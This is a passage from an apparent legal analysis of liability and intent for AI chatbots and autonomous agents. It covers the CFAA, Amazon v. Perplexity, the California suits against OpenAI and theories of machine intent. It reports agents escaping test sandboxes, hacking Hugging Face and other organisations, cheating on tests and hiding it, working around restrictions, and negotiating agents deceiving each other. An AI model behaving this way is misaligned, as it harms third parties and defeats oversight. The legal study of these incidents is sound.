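| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia, 2025) | Negligence, and actual malice for a public figure | Judgment for OpenAI | Knowing that errors happen does not prove fault for one of them |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware, 2026) | Actual malice | Claim may proceed | Earlier complaints may show awareness |
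| *Campact v. xAI* (Hamburg, 2025) | No fault needed for an order to stop | Preliminary order against xAI | Irrelevant, because xAI adopted the post |
| Google AI Overviews (Munich, 2026) | No fault needed for an order to stop | Order against Google, not final | Google controls the system and could check the summary |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (British Columbia, 2024) | Negligent misrepresentation | C$650.88 in damages | Not argued; the airline answers for its website |
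| Liang's case (Hangzhou, 2025–26) | Fault, not strict liability | Claim dismissed | Errors are acceptable if the provider took reasonable care |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida, 2025) | Negligence and strict product liability | Most claims allowed, then settled | Avoided by judging the app's design |

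## What happens when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own?

An AI agent can harm someone by acting directly on their computer, whereas a chatbot's false statement causes harm through the people who read it. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems without being told to. The main American law against hacking, the CFAA, requires an intentional break-in, so these incidents test whether an intent requirement can apply when no person chose the target.

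### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the break-in Hilbert describes at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could hack. According to the law firm DWT (2026), OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them shared a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

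*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". No evidence has emerged that anyone told the agents to enter another company's network, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. But its staff had deliberately switched off the models' safety filters for the tests.

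OpenAI's staff may also have had some warning. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint that draws largely on reports by OpenAI and METR. According to the complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May and later took control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI switched that system off on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. What the staff understood when they restarted the tests matters more to intent than anything the agents did afterwards.

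Other companies then made similar disclosures. Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let a model reach the internet and hack another company. In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. It described the impact as minimal, but said that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Two of the incidents appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profits filed against five AI companies in November. In one, a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and in the other, a model got past a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts.

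OpenAI has also told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

### Intentional access, unintended damage

A person commits the CFAA's broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2), if they intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or go beyond the access they have, and so obtain information. The computer must be a "protected" one, which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet. A private claimant must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Neither a prosecutor nor a claimant has to prove that the defendant meant to harm anyone.

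A separate provision, section 1030(a)(5), covers damage. In Morris's case, the judges had to decide whether "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. Congress has since divided the provision into three tiers that make clear when intent to cause damage is required.

| Tier | What the defendant did | Mental state required about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
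| (A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command | Intent | Ten years |
| (B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | Five years |
| (C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None | One year |

The two longer prison sentences require a serious result, such as $5,000 of loss. The lowest tier requires proof of both damage and loss. "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so reading a confidential file may not count.

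Tier (A) requires intent to cause the damage, tier (B) requires recklessness about it, and tier (C) requires no mental state about it. Tiers (B) and (C) also require intentional access, which (A) doesn't mention. Someone who deliberately breaks into a hospital's computer and accidentally wipes its records can therefore be guilty under (C), even if the loss of the records was unforeseeable. But a person whose software breaks in without their knowledge isn't guilty under (B) or (C), however bad the damage.

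The CFAA lets victims sue, but Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software. A victim who thinks a developer was careless must therefore sue under another law.

### Could prosecutors charge OpenAI?

Several elements look easy to prove in the Hugging Face case. The agents entered computers without permission and obtained information. A corporation can commit the offence, and courts generally treat what employees intend in the course of their work as the corporation's own intent. It would be harder to find an employee who intended the access. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be able to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. If OpenAI learned of the attack days later, prosecutors would need evidence that someone there knew more than the company has said.

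Two former Justice Department officials doubt that a CFAA charge would succeed. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who led a cybersecurity unit at the department, would not consider a charge under the law's present wording. Kiran Raj told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to break into computers. He thought that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intention would be hard to attribute to its developer.

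Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it adds what prosecutors lack, a person whose intent can make an employer guilty. Ohm himself said that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

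Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents could provide a possible basis for liability. He argues that only the company responsible for the first incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this, and that by the third or fourth, a further break-in would be at least "knowing". This argument suits later incidents better than July's, but even then it is incomplete, because the offences require intentional access. Some federal judges, including those of the Third Circuit, count practical certainty as intent, but a company can know that agents sometimes escape without being practically certain that the next test will end in a break-in. The software company that expects one bad purchase in a million is in a similar position.

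A prosecutor could come closer to proving intent by using the dates in the complaint. If messages showed that OpenAI's staff knew on 7 July that agents were entering other people's computers but restarted the tests anyway, jurors might infer that the staff accepted further break-ins as a consequence of the tests. That inference would be much weaker if the staff knew only that agents had taken over an internal system, because OpenAI owned that system and might have thought that switching it off had solved the problem. In both cases, the messages would be better evidence of recklessness than of intent.

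Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The CFAA is a poor fit for that theory because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must be intentional. Jack Nelson, a lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to attack anyone but knowing that it could. That is a reasonable argument for making the developer pay damages, but the CFAA would require the developer to have intended the agent to break into the computer.

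Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. None of the incidents the companies disclosed involved a model created for that purpose.

### Who "accesses" a website through an assistant?

A company could first argue that it never accessed the computer at all. Perplexity, an AI start-up, won an appeal on this ground in August 2026. It makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet came out, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Comet still did not send Amazon a signal showing when the assistant was active, which Amazon could have used to block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a district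 judge temporarily barred the assistant from the store.

The two companies disagreed about whether the assistant's shopping was the user's conduct or Perplexity's. Perplexity argued that software has no intent beyond its user's instructions, so any intent belonged to the user. Amazon replied that the assistant worked out how to shop on its own and that Perplexity's servers directed it, so its autonomous actions were Perplexity's.

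In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order without ruling on anyone's intent. Judge Milan Smith, writing for three judges, began with the word "whoever" in section 1030(a)(2). He relied on a dictionary and a definition elsewhere in the federal criminal code to read it as meaning a person, so the assistant itself could not commit the offence. However advanced it was, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The code's definition also includes companies, so the court next had to decide whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers.

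The judges decided that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, because only the user's browser communicated with them. The assistant took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions for using the site. The Supreme Court has said that access means entering a computer system, and on this record the user entered Amazon's system with the assistant's help.

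Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though this was a civil case, because the same words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. He added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access, which he thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

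The hardest precedent for Perplexity was a 2016 ruling in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Power's users had agreed to the messages, much as Comet's users agreed to the shopping. The judges distinguished the case mainly because the earlier panel had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. That is a fair reason not to treat the assumption as binding, but it doesn't explain how Power's access differed from Perplexity's.

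The ruling also depends on where the software ran. Some agents run on their developer's servers and contact websites from there. A court could then find that the developer had accessed the website, even if the user's request and the agent's purchase were the same as in this case.

The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so the case returned to the district court. They did not consider whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon's computers. They wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort. Amazon remains free to restrict assistants through its contracts with customers.

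### A user who did not expect the access

Comet's users intended to visit Amazon, since they asked the assistant to shop there. The furniture maker's buyer asked an agent for the best price on oak boards and never intended to enter the supplier's account. A court that applied the Ninth Circuit's statement about users as a general rule might still find that the buyer "accessed" the account. That would not make the buyer liable, because the access must also be intentional, and the buyer knew nothing about the password.

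This protects the buyer but could leave the supplier with no CFAA claim against anyone, even though the agent used a stolen password. If the agent ran on the buyer's computer, the software company could argue that it never accessed the account. The buyer could argue that the access was not intentional, and so could the furniture maker, unless one of its managers had known what the agent was doing. If these arguments succeeded, the supplier would have to rely on another kind of claim, such as negligence.

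The buyer's position would change if they saw in the agent's log that it was using the password and let it continue, because they would then know the facts that made the access unauthorised. Perplexity's argument about intent leads to an odd result in this example. If an agent has no intent beyond its user's directions, then nobody intended the access, because nobody directed it.

The ruling could help OpenAI less than it first appears to. OpenAI built the models, ran them and gave them their task, with no customer involved. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one who gains access, then OpenAI was probably the one that gained access to Hugging Face, and the dispute would be about intent alone.

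### The California lawsuits

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did, in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder told WIRED that it went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was doing nothing. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without authorisation, but it is not seeking damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says that the incident was serious but that the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

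LASST relies on the same California law that Amazon used. The law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The Ninth Circuit rejected both Amazon's claim under this law and its federal claim because the user was the person responsible for the access. The facts on this point are better for LASST, because OpenAI started the agents and gave them their goal.

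LASST still has to prove knowledge. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. But OpenAI could have known that without knowing that the agents were entering somebody else's computer. A judge who reads "knowingly" strictly could accept everything LASST says about the weeks before the attack and still reject the claim.

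LASST also cites a California rule, in force since January 2026, which stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't simply blame its agents. But the rule probably doesn't help LASST prove that OpenAI had the required mental state. It only removes a defence, and LASST must still show knowledge as part of its own case.

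The rule refers to harm to the plaintiff, and LASST wasn't the company the agents hacked. LASST says it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can be enough for an organisation to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, the law LASST is using. OpenAI can still argue that LASST chose to spend the time.

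Even a complete victory might achieve less than LASST hopes. According to Bot Mutiny, the proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers or causing its agents to do so. If OpenAI ran another test and its agents escaped without anyone noticing, the company could say it had obeyed the order. An order requiring particular safeguards, such as live monitoring during tests, would avoid this problem.

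California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

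The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring them could be reckless, while missing them would be at most negligent. Internal records could show which OpenAI did. Fifteen other state attorneys general seem to have had this in mind when they told OpenAI in August to preserve everything relating to the incident (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026).

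According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The Commission would not have to prove intent, because the EU's AI Act lets it fine providers of general-purpose models for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones. It is less certain whether the Act applies. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test designed to stay in a sealed environment that then reached the internet doesn't fit neatly into either category.

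### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to amend the CFAA. It would make both the developers of AI agents and their operators, the people or companies that put the agents to work, criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

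News reports describe the bill's standards differently. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. But according to Roll Call, when Hawley announced the plan he spoke of "reckless" design by AI companies and "reckless" deployment by users.

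The bill's effect on operators depends on whether it requires knowledge or only recklessness. If an operator must know that its agent will cause damage, the bill would add little to current law, since few operators in cases like these know that. If recklessness is enough, a manager who watched an agent try other people's passwords and left it running could be guilty. A buyer who typed one ordinary request would not be guilty under either version.

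For developers, the "should have known" version is close to negligence, which makes it much stricter than the present law. It would suit the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to, and the main question at trial would be whether its precautions were reasonable. But a developer could also go to prison for a danger that nobody at the company had noticed. Hawley's version would require proof that someone was aware of the risk, which would again favour a company that had tested too little.

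The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so Murphy will be in the majority and Hawley will lose the chair of the subcommittee through which he promoted the plan. At the subcommittee's September hearing, Democrats favoured mandatory safety standards, while most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed competition with China. President Trump, who has urged restraint in regulating AI, could veto a new version. Even if a new version became law, prosecutors could not use it against anyone for the attack on Hugging Face, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment.

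## Could the law find intent in the AI system itself?

If no person intended the break-in at the timber supplier, a court could look for intent in the purchasing agent. The court would treat the agent's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose, then attribute that conduct to the furniture maker or the software company, much as courts attribute an employee's intent to an employer. The agent would remain property, with no rights, and nobody could sue it.

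Gervais and Nay defend this approach in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They argue that intent in law has never been only a matter of what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. American statutes already let software make contracts that no human reviews, because a person chose to deploy it for that purpose. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular rule.

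The examples don't all support the proposal equally well. Contract law protects people who rely on what others appear to mean, so private thoughts matter little. When a court convicts a corporation, an employee usually had the guilty mind, but nobody had one in the purchasing example.

### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay separate questions of status, attribution and governance. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person, and they would not make it one. Attribution concerns whose conduct and intent the system's behaviour legally counts as. Governance covers the practical arrangements for managing risk and paying victims, such as regulation and insurance. A court can decide attribution without deciding status. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), for example, a federal appeals court treated a recommendation algorithm's choice of videos as TikTok's own expression without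 making the algorithm a legal person. TikTok therefore could not rely on its immunity for other people's posts.

To decide when a system's conduct should count as intentional, they propose five factors, which would apply to the purchasing agent roughly as follows.

| Factor | What supports a finding of intent | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own means under a broad instruction | Strong, since nobody mentioned passwords |
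| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps its objective | Depends on whether it tried ordinary requests first |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Weak, since the supplier did not rely on it |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Weak, if a log records each step |
| Deployment context | It works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | Weak, since it buys timber |

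Gervais and Nay give the factors no weights, and some of them have little to do with purpose. Opacity is one of the factors, but a system isn't more purposeful because nobody understands it, and a log that made the agent's purpose obvious would weaken the case for intent under that factor. They accept that the factors don't prove intent in any deep sense and only justify attribution, so the same system might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. But "intent" then just labels the conclusion that somebody should be held responsible for the harm, which a court could reach without using the word.

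### Fifty trials and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to show that AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of purpose in people. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system despite missing software components, denied file permissions, a network port already in demand by other programs, and a settings file that became corrupted halfway through. Over 50 trials, the agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It usually tried another approach, sometimes in a different programming language, and it never switched to a different task. It succeeded most often when all four problems occurred together, apparently because small repairs were hopeless and it had to start over.

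In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither received a template or any advice on tactics. The agents reached agreement every time, typically in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. They also invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

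These results are hard to assess because Gervais and Nay do not name the models or report how often the server task succeeded. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, built and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering. The absence of "goal drift" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent had one task and no reason to prefer another. The trials show it sticking to a goal that a person had set, whereas the dispute over the purchasing agent is about means that nobody set. The negotiations are more relevant, since the agents deceived each other without being told to.

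Gervais and Nay use the results mainly as evidence about people. A company that knows its agents make up budget ceilings can't easily claim that it didn't foresee the next one. Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute criminal intent to the system itself, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.

### Defining intent for an algorithm

The five factors do not determine whether a system intended a particular result. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (2020) tries to define this using criminal law. It describes a delivery drone crossing a city grid of nine squares, from the bottom left to the top right, with a no-fly zone in the middle. For each square, the drone's software stores the distance it expects still to fly. At the start, this distance is 2.8, the length of two diagonal moves through the no-fly zone (2 × √2). The shortest route around the zone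 is 3.4 (2 + √2). A court could therefore learn from the stored number that the drone planned to cross the zone. If the number had been 3.4 and a gust had blown the drone into the zone, the crossing would have been unintended.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives a more general definition. A system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions when it acts:

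- It could have chosen a different action.
- It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it could have chosen an action that it estimated was less likely to cause it.

A system that intends a result also intends any step necessary to reach it. The purchasing agent meets the first three conditions, assuming it expected the password to work. It could have e-mailed the supplier for a quote, and it could tell that it had logged in. It aimed for a low price, and entering the account was a step towards that. A court might be unsure whether the step was necessary, because an e-mail might have got the same discount. The second half of the last condition, which Ashton calls "implicit aim", avoids this difficulty. Sending an e-mail was less likely to open the account than using the password, so the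 agent intended to open it.

Implicit aim, however, treats some merely risky acts as intentional. Suppose a delivery robot estimates that it has a two-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian on one street and a one-in-a-million chance on another, and takes the first because it is shorter. A safer action was available, so by this definition the robot intends to hit someone. Ashton defends the condition with the example of a person who points a loaded gun at somebody's head and fires. The harm in that example is nearly certain, but the definition doesn't require near certainty. It would remove the distinction between intention and recklessness that the House of Lords defended in *Woollin*.

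Ashton treats causing almost certain side effects as a separate kind of intent, called oblique intent. For example, a person who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths even if the bomb is unreliable, because the deaths are almost certain if it explodes.

### Would it have acted otherwise?

A narrower test of aim depends on whether the system would have acted differently if it could have had the result anyway. Ashton credits this idea to earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop it. In their version, a system that follows plan π intends an outcome Y if some alternative plan π′ satisfies

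E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

U is what the system is trying to maximise, and E is the expected value of U. The alternative plan must become at least as good once the outcome is guaranteed. Y can be a set of outcomes, but it must include only those needed to meet this condition.

Suppose the purchasing agent expects to save $400 by logging in and $250 by sending an e-mail. If access to the account were guaranteed, the agent could read the supplier's lowest price and save $400 without using the password, so it intended to gain access. If the login also locks the supplier's staff out, the lockout is an unintended side effect, because guaranteeing it would not raise the e-mail's expected saving above $250. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton broadens such tests to cover almost certain side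 effects, without requiring anyone to know what the system was trying to maximise.

This result fits the CFAA's focus on intentional access quite well. But even if the agent intended to enter the account, it may not have recognised that it had no permission. Ashton mostly assumes that a system knows its circumstances, whereas a court would need evidence that the agent knew this, such as a heading that described the passwords as stolen.

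Definitions based on the system's own predictions are also hard to apply to systems that learn to react to their current inputs and never predict consequences. Ashton warned in 2020 that, under such definitions, certain designs might never "intend" to break any law, which could protect their owners from prosecution. The alternative is to judge such a system by what it should have predicted, which brings the test closer to negligence.

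### A score for intentional behaviour

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. Their Functional Intentionality Test has five dimensions:

- purpose, or having a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions that nobody prompted
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan despite interruptions
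- coherence, or choosing steps that fit the goal

Evaluators would give each dimension a score from 0 to 4 and take the average. An average below 1 puts a system at level 0, an average from 3 up to 3.6 puts it at level 3, and anything higher puts it at level 4. The proposed tasks include planning exercises, work with several software tools and stress tests.

Chiappetta and Mahari did not test any models. Their only example is an imaginary assistant that drafts commercial contracts, and they score it at about 3.0. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the test, that human scorers may disagree, and that a system might behave differently when it is being evaluated.

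Even a validated score would not prove intent in court, because it describes a general tendency, while legal intent is about a particular act or result. The averaging can also mislead. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 on every other dimension would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although it could not intend a consequence it was unable to anticipate.

The score would be more useful as evidence that a company had been warned. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend closer supervision at higher levels. If the furniture maker had read a report placing its agent at level 3 and still let it buy without approval, the supplier could use the report to argue negligence. They also suggest reducing a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. This would lower the score, but it could also make the system worse at noticing that its next step will hurt someone.

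### The system's records as evidence against its developer

*Operational Agency*, also by Mukherjee and Chang, proposes using a system's behaviour as evidence of human fault. A court would treat the system's built-in goal as evidence of the developer's purpose, its predictions as evidence of what the developer could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of care. A graph linking the people, companies and AI systems involved would help the court divide responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction, because the court looks through the system to the choices behind it.

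They argue that if a developer rewarded a system for getting around copyright protections, that would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, while a goal of maximising user engagement "at all costs" might point to recklessness or negligence. The method is persuasive when the goal is unlawful, but in such cases a court can usually find human intent in the ordinary way, as it did with Coscia's trading software. The method is less persuasive when the goal is innocent, such as a purchasing agent's goal of finding a good price.

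The supplier would therefore have to rely on the agent's predictions. Suppose the log shows that, a second before the login, the agent estimated a 90% probability that the password was stolen. If the software company's staff had read similar entries after earlier purchases, this would be strong evidence against the company. If this was the first such entry, it shows only what the software calculated after release, when no employee was watching. Mukherjee and Chang say predictions of this kind establish "constructive knowledge", meaning what the developer should have known. That can support a negligence claim but does not satisfy a rule that requires actual knowledge.

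### Goals that an observer reads into a system

Almost anything can be described as having a goal. A thermostat behaves as if it wants the room to be warm. Under a simple version of the test, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. The thermostat would pass, because it would leave the heating off if sunshine guaranteed the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test can cover a very broad range of systems, but they think it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent. They prove that the test gives the same answer as their main definition for an ideal agent, which real systems only approximate. Such an agent always finds the best plan however its environment changes, and switches plans only to do strictly better.

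Experiments can still show that a description is wrong. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that other researchers trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. An observer would have said that the agent was trying to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, so "reaching the end" described its goal better.

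Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the same message added that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to bring an ambulance. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions intending to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, it refused the second request because the extra sentence made it look more dangerous. An expert witness who chose the wrong wording could produce a similar false result.

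An expert could test the purchasing agent by running a saved copy 400 times and including the supplier's lowest price in half of the requests. If the agent used the password in 30 of the 200 runs without the price and in none of the others, that would be good evidence that it entered the account to learn the price. The expert would have to recreate the original conditions, including the leaked list.

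Gervais and Nay have a different answer to the objection that a machine's goals are not its own. They say the law has never required intent to originate in the entity that acts, since a corporation's intent also comes from elsewhere. This addresses the objection, but not the risk that a court will attribute the wrong intent to the machine.

### Can a court believe the agent's reasons?

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a court might use this text as evidence of intent, as it would use a trader's e-mails. Gervais and Nay logged such reasoning in the server experiment and measured how often the agent mentioned its earlier failures. Yet the agents in their negotiation experiment gave each other false reasons for their positions. A model can also produce a plausible explanation that had no influence on what it did. A court should therefore give this text more weight when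 it matches the agent's actions, or when changing the supposed reason changes the behaviour.

Ashton sees algorithms as easier to investigate than human defendants, because investigators can examine their estimates directly. That is true of the drone, whose expected distance is a single stored number, but a large language model has no such number for the chance that a password is stolen. Gervais and Nay suggest that a court could draw conclusions against a company that controls a system but can't explain its behaviour. This would encourage companies to keep better records, but it wouldn't make the agent's own explanation more reliable.

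### An innocent buyer

Suppose a court has enough evidence to find that the agent intended to enter the supplier's account. If the court attributed that intent to the buyer, the buyer would be liable for a break-in they neither wanted nor knew about. Because the Ninth Circuit has also said that the user of an assistant is the one who accesses a website, a one-line request for oak boards could then become a federal crime. This would amount to strict liability, but harsher in that the buyer would face the stigma and penalties of a deliberate wrong.

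Gervais and Nay do not propose this for crimes. For civil claims, they reply that people who delegate decisions have always taken the risk of how their agents use their discretion, and that surprise has never been a complete defence in agency law. This is a stronger reason to hold the furniture maker liable, since it chose to deploy the agent, than to hold an employee liable for typing a request. Gervais and Nay concede that the result may be "quasi strict liability" in some cases, and defend it as a way to make businesses bear the risks they create, for example through compulsory insurance. That is a reasonable argument for strict liability, but not for calling the result intent.

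Defenders of attributing intent to an AI system have a stronger answer to the related objection that doing so amounts to granting it legal personhood. A finding of intent under one rule would not carry over to others, a person or company would still bear the liability, and the system would gain no rights.

Ashton is more cautious. Intent in an algorithm doesn't prove the same intent in its owner, though it may be useful evidence of what the owner knew or chose not to find out. Prosecutors also couldn't easily treat the owner as an accomplice, because an accomplice's guilt normally depends on another person's crime, and an AI system can't commit one. *Operational Agency* also requires evidence of each person's own fault. The buyer would probably escape liability, but the case against the supplier would again depend mainly on negligence.

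Roman law offers a compromise, which *Operational Agency* cites as a precedent. Slaves were not legal persons, but some managed a fund for their masters. A master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other dealings connected with it. A modern court could similarly limit the furniture maker's liability to the agent's purchasing budget. The limit would suit unwanted contracts better than break-ins, because a $2,000 budget is unrelated to how much damage a stolen password can do.

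### Legal duties for the agent

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents. These duties would be about as broad as those that apply to people, and the law would require developers to design agents that obey them, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would serve its user but refuse to break the law for them. Its duties would add to the liability of the people behind it, and would matter most where that liability is weak, such as when officials are immune from lawsuits.

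O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about statutes, whereas earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. They also note that leading developers already instruct their agents to obey the law. But instructions may not be enough, since Anthropic found that its models worked around restrictions.

Many laws apply only to someone with a particular mental state, so a duty to obey them seems to require that an AI agent have one. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss this problem alongside the objection that their proposal anthropomorphises software. They are concerned with conduct that "would be illegal if performed by humans". Developers can use that comparison without deciding whether an agent has a mind. They could train the purchasing agent to refuse any login that would be a crime for a human buyer with the same information.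 The comparison is harder to apply when legality depends on purpose, as it does with spoofing. A trading agent would have to check, before placing an order, whether it planned to cancel that order. Ashton's definitions could help, since he designed them partly to let developers screen out unlawful plans in advance.

An agent that broke its duty could not pay damages or go to prison, so a person or company would have to bear the penalty. The supplier's lawyers would then examine whether the software company had trained and tested its agent to refuse other people's passwords, which would not require proving what the agent intended.

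## Can the law judge the decision to deploy instead of the output?

A court that finds no intent behind an output can instead look at an earlier decision a person made, as judges did long before AI. In 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure while driving alone in Buffalo, New York, and his car killed four children. He couldn't have intended anything during the seizure, but he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge him over that choice.

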